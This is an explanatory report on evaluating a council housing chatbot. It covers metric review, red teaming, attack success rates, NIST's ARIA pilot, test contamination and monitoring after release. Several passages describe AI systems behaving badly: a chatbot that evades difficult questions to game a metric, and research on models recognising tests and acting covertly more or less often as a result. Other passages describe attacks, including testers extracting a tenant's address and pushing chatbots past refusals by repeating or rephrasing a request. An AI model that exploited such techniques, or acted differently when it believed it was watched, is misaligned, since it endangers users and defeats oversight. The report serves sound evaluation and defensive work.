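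Reviewers may come to treat completing the list as the purpose of the review. Open Banker's opinion article *Good Intentions — Bad Results* partly blames bank supervisors for this. It argues that they insisted banks keep logs of effective challenge, and that the resulting committees and checklists created an appearance of action. This is one critic's view, but the incentive it describes is easy to recognise. It is much easier to show in a log that somebody objected than that the objection was any good, so people who want to satisfy an inspector will produce more objections.

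It helps a little to ask "Which bad answers did this metric miss?" instead of "Have you validated this metric?", because a team can easily say yes to the second question but has to have looked to answer the first. The office should also let reviewers drop irrelevant questions, as long as they give a reason, and leave time for questions that are not on any list, such as whether the chatbot knows the emergency number for this particular block of flats.

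The changes that result from reviews are a better sign of effective challenge. If ten reviews have not altered a single definition, scorer, threshold or release date, the developers may be exceptionally good, but more likely the reviewers lack competence or influence. The number of changes becomes less reliable as a sign if the office makes it a target, because reviewers will then ask for trivial changes and developers will happily make them.

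### Can AI do the reviewing?

An AI reviewer would be cheap enough to check every metric after every change. Litmus, which PricewaterhouseCoopers built and uses on client projects, partly works this way. Gupta and colleagues designed it to propose metrics from an AI system's source code. They cite an earlier survey of 110 papers on text generation, which found no stated reason for choosing the metric in 76.9% of uses.

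Litmus starts by mapping the system's main components and how each might fail. When the code doesn't establish what counts as good, it asks the people responsible for the system. For example, it might ask whether an answer of "insufficient evidence" counts as a success or a failure, which determines whether a rise in such answers is welcome or should set off an alarm. Litmus then drafts metrics for each component, and a critic model challenges each metric by checking whether it fits the system, whether the data will exist, whether it measures what it should, and whether a higher score is better or worse. The critic passes, rejects or flags the metric.

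For a system that answers scientific questions, the critic rejected 11 of 77 draft metrics and flagged another 10. Most of the rejected metrics did not match the system, such as search-quality metrics attached to a component that only reads PDF files. Removing the 11 reduced duplication among the metrics by about a third, and the rest still covered all six failures the researchers had listed in advance. The toxicity line has a similar fault to the mismatched metrics, because it came from somewhere else and nobody checked that it fitted.

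The evidence that Litmus produces valid metrics is weaker. On 58 scientific questions with known answers, its scores correlated at 0.72 with the correct labels, compared with 0.47 for the best rival method. Litmus also ranked first on two auditing tasks, but its margins of error overlapped with those of its strongest competitor, and an AI model had produced the labels. The critic's contribution to validity is unknown, because only one metric on the scientific task could be compared with the known answers, and the critic did not change it.

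Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared Litmus with people designing metrics by hand. They also did not report whether experts agreed with the 11 rejections, or how many of the 56 metrics that passed were bad. When they replaced the Claude model that applied one rival method's AI-written scoring rules with GPT-5.5, the correlation with the correct labels rose from −0.06 to 0.75. A reviewer who tried only one judge model could have rejected a good set of rules or trusted an unreliable one.

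Much of a challenge team's work requires broader judgement than spotting a search metric used for a PDF reader. The office could test an AI reviewer's judgement by showing it pairs of proposed metrics and asking which is better. Suppose its choices matched experts' on 55 of 92 pairs, or 60%. Guessing would match about 50%. With so few pairs, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 69%, so the AI reviewer might be only slightly better than guessing.

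A current model would very likely distinguish toxicity from harmful advice. It is less clear that it could determine whether the office should count a 28-day deadline as a failure, or whether an 80% catch rate is good enough for emergency referrals. Those judgements depend on what happens to tenants, which the adviser has seen.

An AI reviewer also needs to meet the conditions for effective challenge. It may not be independent if it comes from the same model family as the chatbot or the AI judge whose scores it reviews, since it could share their blind spots. It has no influence unless a person takes up its objections. The OCC used AI to help prepare its framework for examiners, but a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

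It makes sense for the housing office to have an AI critic read the sheet first. The critic can look for formulas that divide by zero, metrics that need data the chatbot does not record, and definitions that differ from the scorers' instructions. The challenge team then reads everything the critic flagged and some of what it passed. The office can test the critic as it would a metric, by hiding ten bad entries, including the toxicity line, among 30 sound ones. If the critic rejected eight of the ten, the confidence interval for its catch rate would be 49% to 94%, so the office would need to plant many more bad entries before letting it review anything alone.

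## What red teams can show about a system and its metrics

A red team looks for failures that the challenge team and the test set have missed, since a challenge team can plant only the kinds of mistake it has thought of and a test set contains only the questions that somebody wrote. The red team changes its approach as it learns how the chatbot responds. Some members act as adversaries, like the tester who posed as a tenant's former partner to get her new address. Others act as tenants who are upset, in a hurry or bad at explaining themselves.

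The roles of ordinary user and attacker both matter in red teaming. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's AI red team in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker forces it out, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

### Finding failures and counting them

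Suppose the tester gets the address once. That disproves the developers' claim that the chatbot never reveals one. Because the office treats leaks as a hard gate, it can delay the release without further evidence. But the office can't tell much from one example about how many tenants are at risk. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a red team that has found a prompt that produces a harmful response may not know how likely the prompt is to do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would also work.

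Red teams are good at finding failures because they concentrate on likely trouble, but this also makes their counts poor estimates of how often the system fails in ordinary use. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice in one ordinary conversation in 1,000, or 200 times a month. A team that held 200 ordinary conversations would have only an 18% chance of seeing it happen. Now suppose that all the failures occur when a tenant mentions an urgent problem in passing, as 2% of tenants do, and that the chatbot fails in 5% of those conversations. A team that suspected this and held 200 such conversations would expect ten failures and would almost certainly find at least one. But applying that 5% rate to all conversations would predict 10,000 failures a month instead of 200.

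Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* against treating red-team data as failure rates in normal use. For Data & Society, a US research institute, they interviewed 26 people involved in red teaming and observed three public events. One interviewee said that a separate measurement phase has to follow red teaming, and that nobody can base a policy on one example because "people push back".

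The housing office can carry out that phase by testing the risky conversations separately, as it does with emergencies. If 40 of 2,000 old emails mention an urgent problem in passing, and the chatbot fails on ten of 200 new messages of that kind, the estimated failure rate is 2% × 5%, or 0.1% of conversations, which is 200 a month. Both counts are small, so the real number could easily be 100 or 400, but the office can rule out 10,000.

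Finding no failures proves little. The office's metric sheet requires no leaks in 300 separate attempts. By the rule of three, a clean result would put the attempts' success rate below about 1%, but only for attempts like those the team made. The team cannot sample from the attempts that real people will make, because nobody has a list of them, and a determined former partner may try something the team never considered. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) concludes that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none, and recommends treating the results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions.

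A clean result means more if the team was capable of finding problems. CSET suggests that exercises to test a model's safeguards should perhaps always include a version without them, for comparison. The housing office could give its red team a test copy of the chatbot with the privacy filter switched off. If the team can't extract addresses from that copy either, the clean result on the real chatbot probably reflects the team or the underlying model more than the filter. The office also needs tests that sample ordinary use, and NIST has tried combining these with red teaming in a pilot.

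### What an attack success rate estimates

Red teams that report a number usually report an attack success rate, the share of their attempts that a scorer judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. People use these rates to rank systems, show that a fix worked and claim that one attack method is better than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the rates often do not support such conclusions. All six authors work for Microsoft, which uses red teaming heavily.

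They compare the problem to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. A doctor who calls the new treatment superior is making a claim about patients who were not in the trial, and is assuming that three-year survival, rather than side effects or cost, is the right basis for comparison. A researcher whose attack succeeds 65% of the time, against 40% for a rival's, needs similar assumptions to call it superior. In both cases, the observed rates are estimates of the underlying quantities that people want to compare.

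For an attack success rate, three choices fix that quantity:

- what counts as success
- which harmful goals the red team samples
- what the attacker may do

A red team's success rate against the housing chatbot can change with the design of the test, even if the chatbot stays the same. The test might count an attack as successful only if it obtains a full address, or it might accept a street name. The attacker might seek only addresses, or also details of rent arrears and health problems. The attacker might have one message or fifty, and might or might not know the tenant's date of birth.

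Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing. For example, no number of patients would justify comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately measure its own quantity.

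### One try or fifty

Published studies often break the condition of coherence by allowing different numbers of tries. Suppose an attempt to get a tenant's address works 5% of the time, and each try is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in 50 tries is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Two red teams can test the same chatbot without error and report very different success rates. One counts each try separately and reports 5%. The other counts a goal as achieved if any of 50 tries succeeds, and reports 92%. A manager who saw only the two figures would conclude that one team was far more skilled or that someone had made the chatbot much less safe between the tests.

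The right figure for the office depends on how many tries the chatbot allows. If it hands the conversation to staff after five suspicious requests and the attacker can't start a new one, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the attacker can keep opening new conversations, even 92% underestimates the risk.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a well-known 2023 study, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one. For each harmful request, the study's own method could succeed with any of 392 answers, while the established method had only one. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try will work at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

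To see how much repetition alone could explain, they put the study's 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models. They used 49 settings for how the models choose words and collected 49 answers to each request under each setting. When they counted each answer separately, the success rate stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings. When they counted a request as successful if any of its 49 answers was, the rate rose under settings that made the answers more varied. Those settings hardly changed the average chance of success, but they gave many requests that had never worked before a small chance of working, and many of those requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

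The result also limits when the calculation that turned 5% into 92% applies, because that calculation assumes every goal has the same 5% chance on each try. If 5% of addresses came out on every try and the other 95% never did, the rate would be 5% after one try and still 5% after 50. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how the successes are spread across goals. The housing office should therefore have its red team record the result of every try, not just a total for each goal. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, these problems are often impossible to correct afterwards without very detailed records.

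Sophisticated attacks may owe much of their apparent success to repetition. The same researchers took 160 requests from another large study and asked a Llama 2 model each one 50 times, without using any attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In the original study, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on that model, and many of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different scorers, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but anyone who claims that an attack is clever should first show that it succeeds more often than repeating the plain request.

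### When the rate measures something else

A rate can also be invalid because the requests behind it are not harmful. Various models complied with between 31% and 52% of those 160 requests on the first attempt, but one of the requests was about how adult websites charge subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that the requests were supposed to violate. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

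The people who build these tests are often unsure what counts as a success. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. Some did not know how to classify an answer that begins with a refusal and then complies. Others wondered whether dangerous-sounding instructions count if they are too inaccurate to work. Those who reused existing collections generally kept the definitions of harm that came with them, although one removed 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with the labels.

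Fiedler's tests showed that a scorer's errors can also differ between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, this difference alone makes two equally vulnerable systems appear to fail 46% and 60% of the time.

Comparing different applications is harder still. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, point out that prompts for a bank's chatbot should be about banking, and that a success rate alone can mislead when the applications differ. They also warn that a rate from one session may not be reproducible, and suggest running the test several times. The housing office can therefore learn little from a supplier's low rate on general prompts about how the system would handle attempts to obtain tenants' addresses.

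The office has a better chance of comparing two versions of its own chatbot, because it can keep the goals, the number of tries and the scorer the same. If the red team repeats the attempts that worked on the old version, the success rate will probably be lower on the new one, because the developers have seen those attempts and fixed the weaknesses they exposed. This shows that the fixes work, but not that the new version is harder to break in other ways. To test that, the team needs to make fresh attempts on both versions, preferably with half the testers starting on the new one, since people get better with practice.

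### Red-teaming the metrics

A red team can attack the office's measurements as well as its chatbot. The challenge team plants errors to measure how often a scorer catches known kinds of mistake, while the red team looks in three places for kinds that nobody planted.

A red team can search for answers that the scorer passes but an expert would call harmful. Suppose a tester posing as a tenant writes, "Can I keep my parking permit if I have to be out by Friday?" The chatbot explains the permit rules correctly. The AI judge compares the answer with the guidance on permits and passes it, but a benefits adviser sees that the tenant may be facing eviction and needs urgent help. The testers can then vary the message to find out whether the judge misses only evictions or any problem that a tenant mentions in passing.

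The red team can also look for people and uses missing from the test population. The office drew its expected mix of questions from past calls and emails, so the mix will include few questions from people who avoid both. Testers might play a twelve-year-old translating for her mother, or a support worker asking about six tenants in one conversation. They should also hold long conversations, because 19 of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had studied only single exchanges. The language of a question can also affect the answer. When one interviewee asked a model in English whether using a phone for a long time would affect his eyesight, it harshly predicted that his eyesight would be ruined. In Chinese, it told him not to worry and to use the phone freely.

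Finally, the team can look for harms that have no metric. A tenant who asks how to complain about the housing office might get a polite reply suggesting that she talk to her housing officer first. The reply is not dangerous, contradicts no guidance and reveals nothing private, so it passes every existing test. But if the chatbot gives everyone this reply, the office will receive fewer complaints and may think its service has improved.

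Microsoft's red team does similar work when a new ability creates a risk that no benchmark covers. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe conversations in which testers played users who were grieving or thinking of harming themselves. With experts in psychology, sociology and medicine, the team is turning what it learned into guidelines with scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and possible harms by severity. Later testers can use these to score replies, so the exploratory work has begun to define what counts as a risky reply.

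Each red-team finding should lead to a new test item, a revised definition or a changed threshold. Otherwise the next version of the chatbot can have the same flaw and still pass the evaluation.

| Finding | Fault in the measurement | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The AI judge passes a reply that ignores a likely eviction | The judge sees only the guidance on the question asked | New test items with an urgent problem mentioned in passing; guidance on both problems for the judge |
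| A child translating for her mother misunderstands a correct answer | The test population contains only adults asking for themselves | New test items written as a child would write them, with young people judging clarity |
| The chatbot steers tenants away from making complaints | No metric covers it | A revised definition of materially wrong advice that includes discouraging a tenant from using a right |
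| A tester gets an address on the eleventh try | The privacy threshold does not say how many tries make up an attempt | A changed threshold: no leaks in 300 attempts of up to 20 tries each |

The new items should go into a separate set, such as the list of cases that must never fail. If the office mixed 100 of the red team's hardest messages into its 4,750 ordinary questions, the failure rate would rise and would no longer describe an ordinary month. The developers will also fix the system's responses to the exact messages they are shown, so someone else should write new versions for the retest.

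A few answers that fooled the scorer do not show how often it is fooled, because the team was trying to fool it. The challenge team can measure how often this happens by planting more answers of the same type.

### Criticisms and replies

Red teaming spread quickly after ChatGPT's release in 2022 and soon drew criticism. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) said that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater". *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observed that developers cite it as proof of their responsibility and regulators rely on it to prevent harm, although the public knows little about it. Both papers describe the field's early years, but more recent work repeats many of their complaints.

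One complaint about red teaming is that nobody knows what the red team was supposed to test. Participants in a CSET workshop in December 2024 acknowledged that the field had no established best practices. When a company says it will red-team a model for safety, people often take this as a promise that the model will be safe. CSET adds that most exercises test only the model, not the system around it.

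A written threat model addresses part of this criticism. CSET gives examples that specify the AI system, its permissions, the people involved, the weakness, the possible consequences and a potential defence. The housing office might write: "A former partner who knows the tenant's name and date of birth uses the public chat window for an hour to find her new address." Microsoft's team uses a similar scheme and starts from the possible harm rather than a favourite method of attack. It also tests whole products, and in one case that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the weakness was in an outdated video-processing component rather than the AI model.

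Testers given a precise scope tend to stay inside it. At a large public event in 2023, the organisers gave participants 21 categories of harm. An interviewee told Singh and colleagues that people with such a list fall back on it, even when invited to look further. Open instructions can cause problems too. In an earlier Anthropic study, crowd workers were free to decide what was harmful, and some filled in templates to finish more tasks. The housing office could spend half the time on written threat models and leave the other half open. A benefits adviser could read the results as they arrive and redirect testers who repeat themselves.

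Critics also say that organisations ignore what red teams find. Singh and colleagues report that organisations rarely told outside testers what they had done about the problems. One tester heard that his prompts might be used to update safety filters but never learned whether they were. Another practitioner called red teaming "kind of a waste of time" when developers have no process for using the results. Confidentiality agreements can make this worse. Some contractors decided not to raise a safety problem with the company that had hired them because doing so might have prevented them from discussing it publicly later.

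Microsoft's practice is a partial answer. For its Phi-3 models, the company used repeated rounds of red teaming and repair, which it calls break-fix cycles. This is Microsoft's account of its own work, and an internal team can far more easily see whether a product has changed than a contractor can. Bullwinkel and colleagues also accept that the work will never be complete and that repairs can create new risks. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era. Singh and colleagues link this to the practice of adding demographic terms to users' prompts to counter stereotypes.

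The housing office can do better than most organisations at little expense by giving every finding an owner and a deadline, retesting after the repair, and telling the tester what happened. If the office decides not to act on a finding, the senior manager should sign a written reason, as she does when she overrules the challenge team.

The third common criticism is about who gets to take part. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) objected that red teaming excludes the many people who lack advanced technical skills. The interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues suggest that this had not changed much in research. All 22 practitioners had a background in computer science, 15 were doctoral students, and none had worked on red teaming with experts from other fields. However, the researchers recruited people through public datasets and papers,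 and only three came from industry, so the study reveals little about the teams inside large companies.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that AI scorers are adequate for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, so Microsoft's team has asked specialists to judge some answers. The team also tested one family of models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The models had received safety training only in English, but their refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. The team does not assume that this holds for languages with less training text, and it wants people from different cultures to help redefine harms for each setting.

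Some practitioners worry about testers who have no training in testing. One complained to Singh and colleagues that companies were using people picked off the street, and asked why anyone should trust their results. Training does help testers search systematically and record what they did. But a community college student at the 2023 event exposed a weakness with a question that a security expert would have had no reason to ask. She asked about her small home town in India, and the model could give only a general answer.

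A sensible red team for the housing office would have someone who understands how the chatbot retrieves its guidance, a benefits adviser and several tenants, including one who depends on translation. The office should pay the tenants and let any tester stop at any time, since some will spend hours reading replies about violence or self-harm. It should avoid paying per failure, because that would reward testers for submitting the same fault in many different wordings.

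## Whether test scores hold up in use

Before the housing office releases its chatbot, it will have results from test questions and from a red team. The two may disagree, and neither shows directly what will happen when tenants use the chatbot. In a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), NIST compared these two kinds of test with field tests, in which ordinary users work with a system on realistic tasks. Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot.

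### NIST's comparison of three kinds of test

The pilot had three tasks. One application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, a meal planner had to respect users' dietary restrictions, and a travel planner had to give factual information. NIST chose these harmless tasks as substitutes for more serious ones. For example, an application that reveals a plot twist might also reveal private information.

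Seven NIST annotators labelled 508 dialogues. Among other things, they recorded whether the application had broken the rules of its task and whether its information was current. Field testers filled in a questionnaire that asked how accurate, complete and helpful the information was, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort the attacks took.

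NIST (2025) published three examples of the resulting risk scores, which run from 0 to 10, with 10 the worst.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field test | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each overall score is the highest of the three test scores. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the pilot's scoring method, confirms this rule. The pilot mostly used averages to calculate the scores that feed into the overall score. The travel planner's red-team score, for instance, is the average of 3.52 from the annotators and 2.24 from the red teamers. Because only the highest test score counts, the meal planner would still score 6.30 overall if every field tester were delighted with it.

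NIST warns that comparisons between the applications are not meaningful because each application does a different task. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores do not yet account for uncertainty, so nobody should use them to rank models.

Comparing the three tests of one application is more reasonable, but their scores are calculated from different inputs. The scores for scripted prompts come only from annotators, while the other scores also include the testers' own opinions and some extra questions. Five of the annotators' questions have scores for every kind of test, and the following figures average only those five.

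| Application | Scripted prompts | Field test |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| TV spoilers | 2.29 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 2.84 |

The travel planner still looks worse in the field than on scripted prompts, and the meal planner still looks much better. Most of the gap for TV spoilers disappears. The extra questions and the field testers' low opinion of the application each account for about half of the rest of its 4.29.

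Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, the model may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble real use. The first reason can't fully explain the gap, because annotators also scored the field dialogues and found much less wrong with them. The third is plausible, because all eight scripted prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one asked for them "the more raw, the better". The high scores also came from small samples.

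The scoring also had problems. When annotators were asked whether an application had broken its rules, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 cases. On a question about superfluous information, the three field tests scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42. Three unrelated applications are unlikely to be so similar in this respect, so these results may reflect the scoring more than the applications.

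According to Greenberg and colleagues, 19 field testers and 51 red teamers gave their opinions, and annotators scored 196 sessions. A pilot of this size can show that an organisation can run all three kinds of test and that a script can make an application look better or worse than a field test does, but not how often this happens or which test best forecasts real use. The field testers were still taking part in a test, and they reported on the questionnaire whether they were likely to cook the meal, not whether they had cooked it or what happened afterwards. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run similar evaluations.

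The housing office could run a small field test with 30 tenants who each bring their own question. It would learn little about the failure rate, but it might discover that tenants ask three questions in one message or stop reading after the first line.

### Why a good score may not last

Even a realistic test can give a score that is too good. One cause is contamination, which means that a model's training data include the test questions. Suppose the housing office publishes its test questions and the supplier's next model trains on 30% of them. If the chatbot then gets 1% of the leaked questions and 6% of the others wrong, it will fail 4.5% of the test questions overall but still get 6% of tenants' new questions wrong. The office can detect this by keeping some questions private and comparing the chatbot's failure rates on the private and published questions. It may find no difference, as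 Artificial Analysis did with its own factual questions.

Developers can also inflate a score by optimizing for the metric instead of the goal, as Goodhart's law predicts. Greenberg and colleagues call this gamification. The evasive chatbot that sent every difficult question to a housing officer was an obvious case, but the inflation can be harder to notice. Suppose the developers write ten versions of the chatbot's instructions, all with a true failure rate of 2%, and test each on a different set of 1,000 questions. By chance, the best version will typically show a failure rate of about 1.3%. If they choose that version and report that rate, they will be claiming an improvement that does not exist. They should test the chosen version again on questions that were not used to choose it.

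Greenberg and colleagues think publishing all the component scores instead of a single number may make both problems less likely. This is reasonable, because readers can then see which component improved, but the pilot did not test it.

A third cause is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

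These scores measure what models can do when asked. A model that can recognise a test may not think about it unprompted, or may behave no differently if it does. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made it act covertly more often, and introducing the thought that it was being tested made it do so less often. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Both findings could be right, because a model might act on a suspicion it never states, or state one and ignore it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims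 based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

For the housing office, test recognition probably matters more for the chatbot's behaviour than for its knowledge. A model that detects a test still cannot quote a page of guidance that is missing from the store, but it might protect the address of "Jane Test, 1 Example Street" more carefully than a real tenant's. The red team should therefore use believable names and take its wording from old emails. It can also make each request twice, once in tidy test language and once as a hurried tenant would type it. If addresses leak only in the second version, a clean result on the first is weak evidence that real tenants' addresses are safe.

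Finally, the world can change after the test. Suppose benefits questions make up 20% of conversations, and a quarter of them are about amounts. If benefit rates rise in April and nobody updates the guidance, 10,000 conversations a month will contain a wrong amount, although neither the model nor the tenants have changed. The mix of questions can also shift. The chatbot gets benefits questions wrong more often than repairs questions, so if benefits questions grew from 20% of conversations to 50%, the overall failure rate would rise from 1.8% to 3%.

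Suppliers also change their systems without telling customers exactly what will be different. A single test cannot detect these changes, so some researchers keep testing. Fortune (2025) reports that a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily in the months before the 2024 US presidential election. The housing office could ask its system the same 200 questions every night and have someone look at any answer whose meaning changed.

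### Which version the testers tested

A dispute over voting information in autumn 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the exact system tested. Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven AI products using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. The two figures differ for the same reason as the housing office's "departure" and "loss" definitions of wrong advice. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) had reported that nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated in a different study,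 which also counted omissions.

The results varied by product. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information in a third of its answers, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. The day before the midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported these findings for NPR, the US public broadcaster, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

Anthropic objected to how the nonprofit had tested its model, Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, the company said that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. A developer interface lets other software send messages straight to a model, bypassing the company's own website or app. The nonprofit replied that it had separately checked Claude's answers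 from the developer interface against those from the web and found them comparable.

The objection is reasonable in principle, since a company can give its website instructions that the bare model lacks. Anthropic said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on its own site to improve answers about how to vote. Comparing answers from the two routes is the right way to respond to the objection, but the strength of that response depends on how many answers are compared. With 100 answers from each route, chance could explain a gap between failure rates of 33% and 25%, even though a gap that size would matter to voters.

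The housing office's chatbot will probably reach the supplier's model through the developer interface, so safeguards on the supplier's website would not protect tenants. Tests on the website could therefore overstate the chatbot's performance, while tests through the developer interface alone could understate it, because the office adds its own guidance, instructions and filter. The office should run its final tests through the chat window tenants will use, and record the model version, settings, instructions and date of the guidance with every result.

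Testers also choose how long the conversation lasts. NPR tested five chatbots, posing as three different voters in New York. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, including one that said the user was "in a hurry", four produced lists for at least some of the voters. A test that stopped at the first reply would have recorded five refusals. OpenAI objected that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair point about how often such lists appear in ordinary use, but NPR still showed that the refusals were easy to get around.

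The nonprofit's results also did not carry over from one language to another. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

### What to measure after release

Because tests before release have these limits, organisations also need to measure the system in use. For the NIST publication *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops on how to do this. They found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary but few validated methods. How often to monitor and how much to automate are still open questions.

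They group monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people experience it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. An office with a small budget could start with four sources of information, which mainly cover whether the system still works as intended and how people experience it.

| Source | What to count | What it misses |
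|---|---|---|
| Sampled live conversations | Failures ÷ conversations scored, with the definitions used before release | Very rare failures, and harm that happens later |
| Complaints | Upheld complaints about the chatbot per 10,000 conversations | Tenants who never learn that an answer was wrong |
| Staff overrides | Chatbot answers that staff correct ÷ chatbot answers that staff review | Conversations that staff never see |
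| Incidents | Each case of serious harm or narrow escape, with its cause | Cases that nobody connects with the chatbot |

The live sample is the most important because it uses the same metrics as the tests, so it can show whether test scores predicted performance in use. It has to be random, because staff who score only the conversations that tenants transfer to them will see far more failures than are typical. Staff should also remove names and addresses before passing the conversations to scorers.

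Suppose advisers score 500 random conversations in the first month and find nine with materially wrong advice. That is 1.8%, the rate expected from the tests, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 3.4%. If the next two months are similar, the office can combine all three months, giving 27 failures in 1,500 conversations and narrowing the interval to between 1.2% and 2.6%. A monthly sample of 500 can reveal a sudden, large rise in the failure rate but not a gradual one.

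A sample of 500 conversations is also much too small to check for harmful advice, which the office limits to 0.1% of conversations. At that rate, the sample would contain half a failure on average. As with the tests before release, the office can check emergencies separately, by having advisers read 300 of the about 2,000 emergency conversations that arise each month.

The other sources help find failures that no metric covers, but their totals are hard to interpret. Complaints may fall because the chatbot has improved or because it now discourages tenants from complaining. Overrides may rise because the chatbot is getting worse or because staff have become more careful. The office should therefore read the complaints and overrides as well as count them.

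### When to revise a metric or threshold

The office should write down in advance what will make it reconsider its measurements, or it will probably do so only when a result is inconvenient. A workable rule is to review a metric within two weeks if any of these things happens:

- The office upholds a complaint, or records an incident, about an answer that passed every metric.
- The confidence interval for the live failure rate excludes the rate that the tests predicted.
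- More than one conversation in ten is about a subject missing from the test questions.

A new model version, new instructions or a major change in the guidance calls for a retest, even if the metrics stay the same.

Thresholds need a stricter rule, because the office may be tempted to relax one that the chatbot has missed. It should change a threshold only when the reason behind it has changed. The office set the 0.1% limit on harmful advice because it could find and correct 200 bad answers a month. If use doubled to 400,000 conversations a month, the same limit would allow 400 bad answers. The office would then have to lower the limit to 0.05% unless it had hired more staff.

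Revising a metric takes more work. Suppose that three months after release, the office has upheld complaints from six tenants who missed an appeal deadline. Each had asked the chatbot how long they had to appeal, and it had correctly answered "one month from the date of the decision". But the tenants had counted from the day the letter arrived or the day they asked the chatbot. The answers had passed because they matched the guidance.

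The first item on the list applies, and the challenge team and two tenants review the definition of materially wrong advice. They add a fifth error, which is an answer about a deadline that does not help the tenant work out the actual date. "You have one month" is a clear case of this error. An answer that explains how to count but gives no example is borderline, and the group decides to pass it.

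Before adopting the change, advisers score the same 1,500 live conversations under both definitions. They also rescore 1,500 telephone calls, because the chatbot meets the threshold only if its rate is, with 95% confidence, no more than one percentage point above that of telephone staff.

| | Chatbot failures | Telephone failures | Difference | Upper limit of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
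| Old definition | 27 (1.8%) | 27 (1.8%) | 0 points | 0.8 points |
| New definition | 45 (3.0%) | 30 (2.0%) | 1.0 point | 1.9 points |

The chatbot passed under the old definition because it was as good as the telephone service, but it fails under the new one even though its answers have not changed. Telephone staff do better because they usually ask for the date on the letter. If the office had forgotten to rescore the calls, it would have compared 3.0% with 1.8% and made the chatbot look even worse.

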